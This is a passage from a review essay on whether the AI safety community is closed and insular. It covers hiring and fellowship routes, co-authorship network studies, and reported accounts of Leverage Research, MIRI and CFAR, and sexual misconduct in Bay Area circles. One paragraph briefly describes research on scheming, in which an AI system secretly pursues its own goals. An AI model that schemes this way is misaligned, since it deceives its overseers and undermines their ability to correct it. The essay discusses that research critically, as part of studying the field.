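The surveys contain much less information about who could leave. Fellowship surveys mostly cover people who got in, and people who later gave up are probably less likely to reply. Any account of how easy it is to leave therefore has to rely mostly on how the job market works.

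In the invented example, an insider needs an average of 10 applications to get a job and an outsider needs 50. An insider who falls out with the only people who can vouch for them could become an outsider without getting any worse at the work. If they expect this, they may keep quiet about a disagreement even if nobody threatens them, which is anticipation by an employee instead of a grantee.

Someone who leaves one Coefficient-funded non-profit because of its funder's influence may find that the obvious alternatives have the same funder. Leaving is harder for foreign staff, because most US work visas depend on an employer, and someone who resigns generally has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor or make other arrangements. A BlueDot career grant won't solve this, since BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* states that recipients are not its employees. People who came to the Bay Area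 for a fellowship also lose their free housing when it ends, and those who live with colleagues may risk losing their home if they leave their job.

But many people in the field have good alternatives. Engineers can go to ordinary technology companies, and AI companies and governments employ safety researchers. Organisations are so short of senior researchers that anyone with a strong record should find another job quickly, even after an argument. Juniors have less bargaining power, and Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. Generalists, who run operations and programmes, may depend most on goodwill. Żurek thinks personal connections are their most promising way to a first job, because most fellowships select for research skills.

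### Ways in for people without contacts

Open tests let applicants show what they can do without knowing anyone. In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 applicants because they had done well on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the usual way. The test therefore identified applicants whom mentors wanted but the rest of the process had undervalued.

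The test doesn't seem to measure what makes a good fellow. In three cohorts, coding scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because mentors rated only successful applicants, which makes any relationship harder to see. MATS's analysis still recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does. These trials would be much closer to the real job, but they would favor people who can take four weeks off.

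In 2026, MATS also replaced separate reviews by each mentor's team with a central, partly anonymous first review. According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, results by gender barely changed, and there was too little data on race to say much. The number of applicants had grown from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts, so more people were at least hearing about the programme.

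Reapplying also seems to help. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have improved, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied. Either way, a route that often takes two attempts favours people who can wait.

BlueDot's grants are meant to pay for some of that time, but few of the 1,276 grants in the usual total, which Manifund counted by November 2026, paid for a change of career. A later count in BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 rapid grants, which average about $3,200 and mostly support projects, events and tests of ideas. It also lists 84 career transition grants, which average about $63,000 and make up 6% of all the grants on the list and 45% of the money.

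A BlueDot career grant pays $20,000 to $200,000 to someone who works full-time on getting into AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants need evidence that they have already started, but they don't need to have taken a BlueDot course or worked in the field. BlueDot may contact a reference, and it offers successful applicants advice and introductions. It therefore tries to give outsiders contacts as well as money, which makes sense if employers keep relying on people they trust.

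In September 2026, Coefficient handed its career funding programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Different people now choose the recipients, but some of the money still comes from Coefficient, so the programme is less independent of the main funder than it looks. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that its first 77 rapid grants went mostly to participants and facilitators on its courses. BlueDot now accepts applications from anyone outside 23 countries and territories to which it can't send money. These include India and China, which have more than a third of the world's people.

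### How many good outsiders there are

Żurek's review does not establish whether employers are missing many people like the 64 in the invented example. Generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but Żurek heard that almost none meet employers' expectations. That could mean few outsiders are suitable, or that employers expect knowledge only insiders have had a chance to acquire.

Żurek also claimed that there were almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. When a commenter questioned this, Żurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find as a group. Another commenter pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have been building organisations for decades. That is the better argument, because AI safety organisations that wanted experienced field-builders could advertise to those movements before concluding that they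 can't find any.

Żurek found almost nothing public and recent about hiring in AI governance, no reliable count of the people working on AI safety in 2026, and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Żurek, who had been in the field for only four months, acknowledges that the review relies heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient's staff. Much of what people believe about this job market therefore comes from one training programme and the adviser to one of its donors.

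*Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* (2026) describes a small attempt to reach people outside the field. In May 2026, a former Google employee who organises EA activities in San Francisco invited laid-off technology workers to talk about AI safety careers. Within a day, 27 people had asked for a call. About 11 calls had taken place by early June. Many of the callers needed an introduction to the field itself, and even experienced professionals found the guides and job boards confusing. By July, one person had won a place in a security residency and another had reached the late interview stages for an operations job. The organiser had also made five personal introductions.

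The organiser found it hard to give people as much conviction as employers may want unless they already shared an EA or longtermist outlook, which puts great weight on effects in the far future. The organiser was unsure whether a skilled person who cares about the problem in a more ordinary way should need that conviction to get a job. If employers do require it, wider advertising will bring in people with new skills and backgrounds but relatively few who disagree with the field's main assumptions.

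## Network studies and ethnography: how closed the field is

Organisations inside the field supplied most of the evidence on hiring. Outsiders have also studied AI safety, by describing its institutions, mapping co-authorship and questioning researchers. One of their studies shows that nearly everyone in the field is connected, and others show that the field has little contact with neighbouring fields. Both can be true, because a group can have many ties among its members and few to anyone else.

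### How the field spreads its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, often met effective altruists at AI events while a graduate student at Berkeley, and they seemed to Ahmed a tight cluster on the edge of the mainstream. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she decided to study them because in 2022 the FTX Future Fund seemed likely to give them far more influence. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began with the fund's grants, and *First Monday* published their study in 2024.

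Shazeda Ahmed describes AI safety as having its own epistemic culture, meaning its own habits for producing knowledge and deciding which claims to trust. Doctors trust randomised trials, for example, and mathematicians trust proofs. Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) lists the four places where she sees this culture: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

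Ahmed explained some of these channels in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours steers people towards problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and for years it ranked AI risk high among them. On the forums, people build on one another's work within days, without peer review. The field's own organisations produce surveys and forecasts about the danger of AI, which reach journalists and officials.

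The channels strengthen one another. A student who finds a job through the careers site may choose a research problem because of a forecast, post the results on a forum and later advise the next student. The channels can also let outsiders in, as when a prize goes to someone with no contacts, although the sponsor still picks the question and the judges.

Ahmed and colleagues show how AI safety reproduces its ideas, but not that it does so in a more closed way than a field such as economics. Every research field trains newcomers and awards prizes, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't study another field in the same depth.

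The Future Fund paid some computer science professors to do research instead of teaching for a semester. According to Ahmed, the professors thought of this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the donors' ideology. If so, they had little reason to slant their results, because they didn't know what would please the donors. The fund could still have picked professors whose work already suited it.

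Ahmed also says that people on the forums have advised one another to play down a project's links to EA, which would make the network look smaller from outside than it is. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that the belief that human-level AI is coming attracts far more funding than work on AI's everyday harms. She gives no totals, and the comparison would depend heavily on which projects are counted, as does Coefficient's share of AI safety funding.

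By 2025 Ahmed was calling the result an "epistemic monoculture" and presenting preliminary findings from interviews with alignment researchers. That is a stronger claim, and some of Ahmed's observations don't fit it well. Most interviewees seemed earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists or longtermists. Some people wore EA clothing but said they liked the community without accepting all its ideas. A monoculture should have fewer dissenters, though these people may still share more assumptions than they realise.

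Ahmed takes part in this dispute as well as observing it, and has urged policymakers to resist the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety. The editors of the *First Monday* issue told Hendrix that several of its papers had struggled to find a publisher, and that contributors reviewed one another's work. The critics had therefore checked research within their own small group, much as the AI safety community does. This doesn't make them wrong, but it suggests that any small group with an unpopular view may end up relying on sympathetic reviewers.

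### Who writes papers together

Co-authorship records are less open to interpretation. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by doctoral students in social science at Columbia University, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Two people have a tie if they wrote a paper together, and the tie is weaker the more authors the paper has. Each pair on a paper with n authors gets a weight of 1/√(n − 1), so two people who wrote a paper by themselves get a weight of 1, while any two of 101 co-authors get 0.1.

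Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them, though these chains could be very long. If the 1,815 authors stood in a line and each had co-written only with their neighbours, all of them would be in one component, yet only about 0.1% of the possible ties would exist. The students take the 95% figure as a sign of a densely connected community, but it can't show whether the field is dense enough to agree too early in the way Zollman's model predicts.

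The students also measured betweenness, which is how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Suppose ten university researchers have all written papers with one another, and so have ten company researchers. The only link between the groups is Mira, who has written with all twenty. All 100 shortest chains between the two groups run through Mira, and everyone else has a betweenness of zero.

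Authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them changed sector mid-career. The students conclude that a small group of people who have worked in both universities and companies connects the field.

The 60% and 10% figures can both be right if at least five in six authors are tied at zero, which would leave no more than about 300 people above the threshold. A full quarter of the authors would be about 454 people, and 60% of that is 272, but 10% of all authors is only 181. A tie that large is plausible because anyone who appears on only one paper scores zero, since that paper's authors all have direct ties to one another.

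But this also weakens the students' conclusion. An author with one paper in the collection has no betweenness and has had only one chance to list an employer. People with several papers are more likely to have both high betweenness and several affiliations, even if changing jobs does not help them connect separate groups of authors. Comparing only authors with two or more papers would be a fairer test.

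In a second network, made up of institutions, elite universities are the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university but rank much lower, because they have fewer ties to other well-connected institutions. The students call the companies "surprisingly insular".

The institutional network has an assortativity of 0.087, on a scale where 1 means every tie joins two members of the same kind and 0 means ties form without regard to kind. The post doesn't specify which trait the students used. If it was the type of institution, and universities and companies each had half the ties, 0.087 would mean that about 54% of ties joined two institutions of the same type, compared with 50% by chance. A paper written entirely within one institution, such as Anthropic, creates no tie in this network, so the figure covers only collaborations between institutions.

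The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, develops the same idea using experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements. It treats the field's ambiguities as useful to the people trading rather than as signs of immaturity or deception.

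Readers objected mainly to the choice of papers. The students chose them by hand, starting from landmark papers and adding others from X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (a more selective offshoot of LessWrong), and searches for prominent researchers. They checked the result against four reading lists because they wanted the works that practitioners consider essential. One reader replied that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that lists from fellowship programmes would yield 400 to 500, many of them missing from the students' 200.

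The same reader thought fellowships might explain why universities looked so central. Fellowships use mentors from other organisations, and fellows may list their university on a paper they wrote during the programme. The students agreed that this could distort the map and said they would look into it.

Searching for prominent names tends to make a network look connected, since every famous researcher brings in a group of co-authors. It also misses the people who matter most for judging whether a field is closed, because someone whose work the field ignores won't be on its reading lists.

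### Separation from AI ethics

A larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines how much AI safety researchers work with researchers in the closest field, AI ethics. AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased hiring software and false arrests from face recognition. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow them to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. About 45% were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics and 9.5% about both.

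They then mapped the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of ties joined two people on the same side. Chance alone would produce about 51%, given how many ties each side has. But two features of the method make the divide look wider than it probably is.

First, 51% of these authors had written about both safety and ethics, but the study's figures leave no room for a mixed group. Its separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% only if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. Roytburg and Miller can't have dropped the mixed authors, because when a safety author and an ethics author share a paper, at least one of them has written about both subjects. They must have classified at least some mixed authors as either safety or ethics authors. Many people on each side of the gap have therefore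 done some work on the other side's subject.

Second, an author's side depends on their papers, and co-authors share at least one, so they will often be on the same side for that reason alone. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with copies that had randomly shuffled labels, but that doesn't solve the problem, because shuffled labels don't depend on shared papers.

Their other measures show a smaller difference between the real network and the shuffled copies:

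| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

Safety and ethics researchers are harder to link than they would be if the labels were assigned at random, but not by a huge margin. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, so most paths run through them, including those between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller rightly stress that contact between the fields depends on a tiny elite, 1% of authors or about 46 people, but these people would be nearly as important if the labels were random.

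The study excludes preprints, company reports and forum posts, so it leaves out much of what the Berkeley core writes. Its keywords also match work by researchers who make AI models more robust or secure and may have no connection with EA or LessWrong. The study covers safety research at academic conferences, which is probably the part of the field with the most contact with outsiders.

The field's boundaries are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety. They argue that this conflicts with the way many AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Under that definition, ethics researchers belong to the field, and the gap between them and other safety researchers is a division within it.

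The gap may also reflect a disagreement about what matters. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, and some engineers think calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. People who disagree about this may not want to write papers together, even if they know and like one another.

### Why so few studies involve people

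AI safety researchers rarely run experiments or interviews with human subjects, although their field aims to protect people. A closed field might neglect methods its members never learned. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why studies with human subjects are rare.

Respondents rated each obstacle from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, a shortage of participants 1.8 and a shortage of collaborators 1.7. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another abandoned a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant.

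These practical obstacles explain much of the shortage, but researchers' training and contacts also matter. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those in governance or social research, and they saw less advantage in human studies than social researchers did. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about benchmarks, hid other interests inside what looked like an ordinary AI project.

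Bo and colleagues point out that grant programmes with technical titles, such as the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute, can deter proposals for human research. Coefficient's list of wanted projects can have the same effect.

The survey probably understates the resistance to human-subjects research. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and they suspect that sceptics of human-subjects methods were less likely to volunteer for an interview. About 71% of respondents worked in academia, so the survey provides little evidence about non-profits in Berkeley. The survey team also do human-subjects research and recommend more funding for it.

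### Why the pictures differ

The Columbia students' co-authorship study found that universities, companies and non-profits work together on AI safety. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study found that safety researchers work with ethics researchers less than chance would predict. Converted to the same scale, Roytburg and Miller's figures give an assortativity of about 0.66, compared with the students' 0.087. Even allowing for the flaws in both numbers, subject seems to divide researchers much more than type of employer does.

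Someone who moves from a university to Anthropic and then to a non-profit connects three kinds of institution, but may take the same assumptions to all of them. In the Columbia network, that career would count as a sign of openness, while Ahmed and colleagues would see it as one way the community spreads. This matters for the argument about independence because a map of institutions doesn't show which interpretation is right.

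None of these studies directly measures who is friends with whom, who lives together or who shares a donor. Ahmed and colleagues used a funder's grants to find their subjects but didn't map the ties the money created. Both co-authorship networks leave out ties between housemates who have never written together, and they link strangers who are listed on the same 101-author company paper. Co-authorship could therefore make the Berkeley core look either looser or tighter than it is.

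Researchers could measure at least the funding ties by matching grant records to author lists. If people with the same main funder co-wrote papers much more often than others working on the same topic, that would be evidence that funding helps shape the network. It still wouldn't show whether funders brought these people together or chose groups that already existed.

### The cost of leaving academia

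*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in *Transformer*, makes the strongest case that being closed has harmed the field's research. It argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities by creating their own system of training, funding and publishing, and lost much of their outside criticism as a result. *Transformer* is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient, so the article is also a small piece of evidence that grantees can criticise the field their funder built.

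AI safety researchers had good reasons to leave academia. Until recently, most academics regarded worries about AI wiping out humanity as fringe, and universities can't afford to train the largest models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

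Familiarity also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Employers gave the same reason for relying on references.

The article's best evidence of harm concerns mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complained that newcomers to interpretability often rediscovered existing methods because they didn't engage with academic conferences. Reviewers who knew the older literature could have prevented some of this duplicated work.

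Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the topic's popularity on Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The grant records support the part about Anthropic's leaders better than the part about grantmakers, since companies paid for much of this work.

The article also describes a paper that compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago. Its authors thought that worried researchers might read too much into ambiguous behaviour, especially when a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stricter standards of evidence. A closed field would lack this kind of criticism, so at least some of it is reaching researchers.

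In a small pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten included a fairly detailed discussion of their own limitations. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded them alone.

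This method would find few replications in any field, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. To show that alignment research has an unusual problem, Navaie would need to follow the same papers for a few years and do the same for ordinary machine learning papers.

Readers of Transformer disputed several points in the article. One said that most MATS fellows publish at a major conference, that MATS sponsors one of the largest, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had twice as many good projects as it could fund in a £15 million grant round. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because organisations such as BlueDot now advertise well beyond the EA and Rationalist communities.

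Conference records support the reply about publishing. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely about safety at the twelve venues they studied, although their broad keywords include many authors from outside the community that *Transformer* describes. But conference reviewers mostly judge whether a paper's methods support its result. They are less likely to ask whether the question was worth a donor's money or whether the research programme rests on a mistaken view of AI.

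Grants to academics have a similar limitation, because the funder still decides which problems they cover. A professor who thinks alignment is the wrong problem is unlikely to apply to the Alignment Project and would have a hard time winning a grant from it. But grants to academics do bring in people with other training, whose salaries don't depend on the field's donors, and this makes it easier for them to publish unwelcome results.

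One reader defended the field's insularity, arguing that every fast-moving group is insular and that academic committees reward safe, incremental work. Another doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison, which is reasonable, since professors also review their friends' papers and hire their colleagues' students. The Columbia students say they want to map another field in the same way, perhaps another branch of computer science or AI capabilities research. That would give the first real indication of whether AI safety is unusually closed.

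## First-person accounts and reporting: work, housing and dissent in the Bay Area

Most evidence about shared housing, romantic relationships and fallings-out comes from people who have lived in the community and from reporters who interviewed them. In the hostile essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, software engineer Duncan (2026) rejects the idea of a secret society and describes a social scene in which friendships, funding and romances overlap.

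Witnesses usually come forward because something went badly wrong. Their accounts can establish that it happened and suggest why, but can't show how common it is or whether it happens more often in AI safety than elsewhere.

### Why some close groups worked

Brennan comes closest to comparing groups that went wrong with one that turned out well. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with small groups on the edges of the Rationalist community, and also spoke to people who knew the community's early years. The groups that went wrong included Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose belief system drew on a role-playing game; Leverage Research, a private institute that studied psychology; and the Zizians, a splinter group outside the funded organisations, which Brennan connects with six violent deaths. Members of Benton House also lived together and believed they had a mission to save the world,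 but that group turned out well.

Brennan asked people what an ordinary day was like. Former residents of groups that worked well remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and helping someone immigrate. People from the troubled groups remembered constantly talking about one another. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades.

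The same difference appeared inside Leverage. Teams with an outside goal, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while teams that spent their days on long psychological sessions did worse. It is much harder to disprove a theory about a housemate's hidden motives than to check whether a program runs. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) also worked on psychology, but it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and Brennan doesn't think it got as bad as Leverage.

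Some of this difference may come from who joined. People who were coping well may have preferred practical projects, while people in distress may have looked for a group that promised to fix them. Ten interviews can't separate the two explanations.

Isolation often began with sensible arrangements. Leverage's researchers lived together to save money, and the institute provided meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. Some researchers found themselves helpless after they left. The wider community made the isolation worse, because members had to defend or apologise for Leverage at parties and so went to fewer of them.

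The leader of Black Lotus isolated people on purpose. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others what they thought and sent one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If only a quarter of followers would take his side on a given complaint, asking four of them would give him a 68% chance of finding at least one who did. The objector would then hear a sincere defence from a friend. A funder that supports only researchers who already agree with it gets a similar result.

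Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people could have very good or very bad experiences in the same organisation. She said one of the major differences was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

Most of Brennan's interviewees said that a troubled group's beliefs were the main cause of its problems, whereas many academics treat the beliefs as an excuse for control that works through isolation, threats or lack of sleep. At Leverage, for example, members practised saying what they "really" believed, and someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship over what had only been a bad mood.

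Former members may prefer this explanation because it is more flattering to have followed an argument too far than to have submitted to a bully. But it has some independent support, since a man accused of a killing connected with the Zizians seems to have had little contact with their leader beyond reading her blog.

Brennan traces part of the danger to two qualities rationalists admire. They try to "take ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever a convincing argument implies, and they value "agency", the willingness to break conventions to reach a goal. The same qualities helped them take COVID-19 and AI risk seriously before most people did.

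Close ties make it easier to act on unusual ideas, because friends offer money and spare rooms and make a strange plan feel normal. But many people were probably inclined to act on such ideas before they arrived. The Sequences attract readers who want to think differently and help save the world, and only a minority of them move to Berkeley.

Mutual help depends more clearly on close ties, since few people would take in an unemployed stranger. One of Brennan's interviewees thought that early members had helped struggling newcomers and then, once they were doing well themselves, "pulled the ladder up behind them". Brennan wasn't sure this was true and still sees a lot of support for people with trauma or mental health problems. Bay Area rents also push people into shared houses whether or not they want a community.

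Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate and to have several friends who aren't rationalists. This advice would have protected many people at Leverage, but it would also have ruled out some of the help that worked at Benton House.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011, with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel. In September 2021, a LessWrong user posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a list of facts that people close to Leverage had known for years but nobody had published in one place. The user posted it because Anders was seeking money in a new field, where funders might not have heard these facts.

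In a dense network, warnings can travel quickly by word of mouth, so insiders may feel no need to write them down. Word of mouth protects insiders fairly well, but not students who have just arrived or donors from other fields. Anyone who publishes a warning takes all the risk of a quarrel, mostly for the benefit of strangers.

People also kept silent for reasons other than friendship. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published her own long account a few weeks later. She wrote that departing staff had signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage, and that it had taken her years to trust her own judgement again. Another person who had dealt with both Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism said that legal threats from both organisations had discouraged people from speaking.

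Curzi described trainers who did deep psychological work on people they lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. Senior members analysed junior ones, and the reverse almost never happened. A supervisor told her that Anders might be the best philosopher who had ever lived. She wrote that the plan for saving the world needed "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks".

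*About Leverage Research*, a summary on LessWrong, reports broad agreement that Leverage harmed at least some of its members. Some people call it a cult. Others, including a former staff member, Cathleen, describe people who tried something difficult, and argue that adults should be free to join experiments that may go badly. One former member, who worked mainly on an outside company, considered the experience clearly positive overall but accepted that others fared much worse.

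Consent is a reasonable defence of a hard job or an odd theory, but a much weaker one when the organisation asking for it also provides a person's home, income, friends and therapy, because refusing puts all of them at risk. After the original project broke up in 2019, Leverage itself separated work from personal life.

The best-known later history of Leverage shows how hard it is to find a neutral witness. Lydia Laurenson published it in July 2026 with a $35,000 grant from SFF, whose main donor had also funded Leverage. In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris calls it "paid propaganda" and doubts that a vocal critic could have raised as much. New York magazine had commissioned the piece, but Laurenson withdrew it because she thought any version the magazine ran would be subtly hostile to Leverage.

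The conflict of interest is real, but Laurenson's history includes much that its funders must have disliked. It describes screaming and crying that a recruit heard through the walls, and a former member whose panic attacks are still too severe for him to drive. These admissions are fairly good evidence because they are inconvenient for the funders. It is harder to trust that the history is complete. Oliver Habryka, who once interned at Leverage and helped to design SFF's process, thought almost all of it literally true but complained that it omitted what he describes as Leverage's attempt to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism.

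### MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disagreed with readers who took Curzi's account as proof that trouble came from isolated groups with a strong leader and that the main institutions had better habits. Taylor (2021) wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around those two organisations, and that fear had kept her from saying so earlier.

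Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 that involved psychedelic drugs, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She counted at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had entered psychiatric institutions. Whether that number is surprising depends on how large the circle was and how many members had been unwell before they joined, and nobody knows either figure.

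Taylor blamed part of the strain on secrecy. As MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, researchers began secret projects, and managers told them not to ask one another what they were working on. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing her own estimate of when such AI would arrive, saying that open discussion might bring it closer. She felt unable to describe these restrictions in public, which made it hard to get an outside opinion on whether they were reasonable.

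Close ties don't explain this secrecy well. People who believe a research result could speed up a catastrophe have a reason to keep it quiet even if they dislike their colleagues, and commercial laboratories keep secrets too. But close ties probably made the secrecy harder to bear. Taylor's friends and housemate came largely from the same community, so she had few people outside the dispute to talk to.

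Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. Taylor had described a plan to use an AI to design technology for copying a human mind. Soares said he had offered it as his best concrete idea so far, without much confidence that it would work. He also worried that a reply from a former employer might discourage other people from complaining.

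Other staff disagreed about how typical her experience was. A person who had worked at CFAR and then MIRI for six years had seen little like it, but said this didn't make her account false, because people at the two organisations had very different working lives. Another former CFAR employee said that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, offered a different explanation in a comment under Taylor's post. He argued that most of the people who broke down had belonged to a circle that regarded MIRI, CFAR and society in general as corrupt. He said its members encouraged drug use and discouraged psychiatric treatment. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for every point. One person whose breakdown others had attributed to the circle's leader denied that the leader had caused it.

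Alexander's comment changed the reception of the post. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor reported that the post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61, while his comment had reached 382. Readers may have learned something important from him, or they may have trusted a famous member over a less famous one, and the scores fit both explanations. The scores also don't show how many people voted each way, because LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of well-established users.

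Even if Alexander's explanation is correct, close ties would still have played a role, because the circle found its members through the same friendships and events as everyone else. Taylor wrote that ordinary companies also damage people's mental health, and she didn't claim that other careers would have been safer. She also wrote that she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a doctorate.

### Work, housing and sexual misconduct

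In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected with effective altruism had alleged misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Its reporter spoke to more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people the women had told at the time. Much of the alleged misconduct took place in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and overseas.

One woman said that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards jobs, had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She then learned she was expected to stay at his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. Later that month, a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism identified himself as the man, apologised and resigned. A hotel booking or a rule against recruiters hosting candidates would have prevented much of this.

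Another case concerned a shared house in San Francisco, run by a man and a woman, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. The man's former girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct, and his co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations and said his co-leader was using them to take control.

The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a 27% to 96% chance that any given resident was living with someone who had. The arithmetic is correct for about 31 people, but the chance that at least one person in a large group has committed sexual assault is almost no help in judging one man whom two women have accused.

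The residents then called in a mediator from the community. Both women remembered the mediator casting doubt on their accounts and stressing the damage to the man's career, and one recalled being advised never to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that she had believed the women and that they had misrepresented her words. She often advises against involving the police because it can cause further distress. She recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did.

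In a separate dispute, the same mediator was dating the accused man, though she didn't consider her role there formal mediation. An outside professional might also have handled either case badly, but would not have had friends or a partner to protect.

The following month, Bloomberg published similar allegations from eight women in overlapping rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety circles. Five alleged sexual assault or misconduct. One said that she lost job offers and speaking invitations after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, and that people told her the allegations would harm AI safety.

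Bloomberg also described how CFAR mishandled abuse allegations. In 2018, two people said that a former leader of Black Lotus, who had volunteered and worked at CFAR, had abused them when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of an earlier investigation that largely cleared him and described him as an ally. After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, dissolved the committee and barred him from its events. He didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

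On LessWrong, critics of the Bloomberg article pointed out that the community had already expelled some of the men the article described. A female alignment researcher wrote that she had never experienced anything close to misconduct in the community. Another reader replied that abusers choose their victims, so one woman's good experience is little evidence of what others experience.

A woman who complains in a close community may be accusing her landlord's friend, her employer's colleague or the person whose reference she needs. Close ties therefore give people reasons to stay silent and give others reasons to doubt those who complain. But two other explanations could account for many of the same stories.

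One is the ratio of men to women. More than 70% of effective altruists were men in a 2020 survey. A commenter on the Bloomberg article imagined a group of 1,000 people in which 1% of men harass women:

| Women in the group | Men who harass | Women | Harassers per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 7 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 9.0 |

A group that is 30% women has more than twice as many harassers per woman as an evenly balanced group, even when the men behave no worse. The same arithmetic applies to any male-dominated field.

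The other explanation is that powerful people everywhere protect colleagues they consider valuable. *Reflecting On a Few Very, Very Strange Years* (Astrix, 2026) alleges that sexual violence remains a problem in Rationalism, effective altruism and other Silicon Valley subcultures. The essay is modelled on Susan Fowler's 2017 account of Uber, in which managers declined to discipline a harasser because he was a "high performer". They did so without living in a group house or thinking they were saving the world. Still, believing that someone's work may prevent human extinction could make this excuse more tempting.

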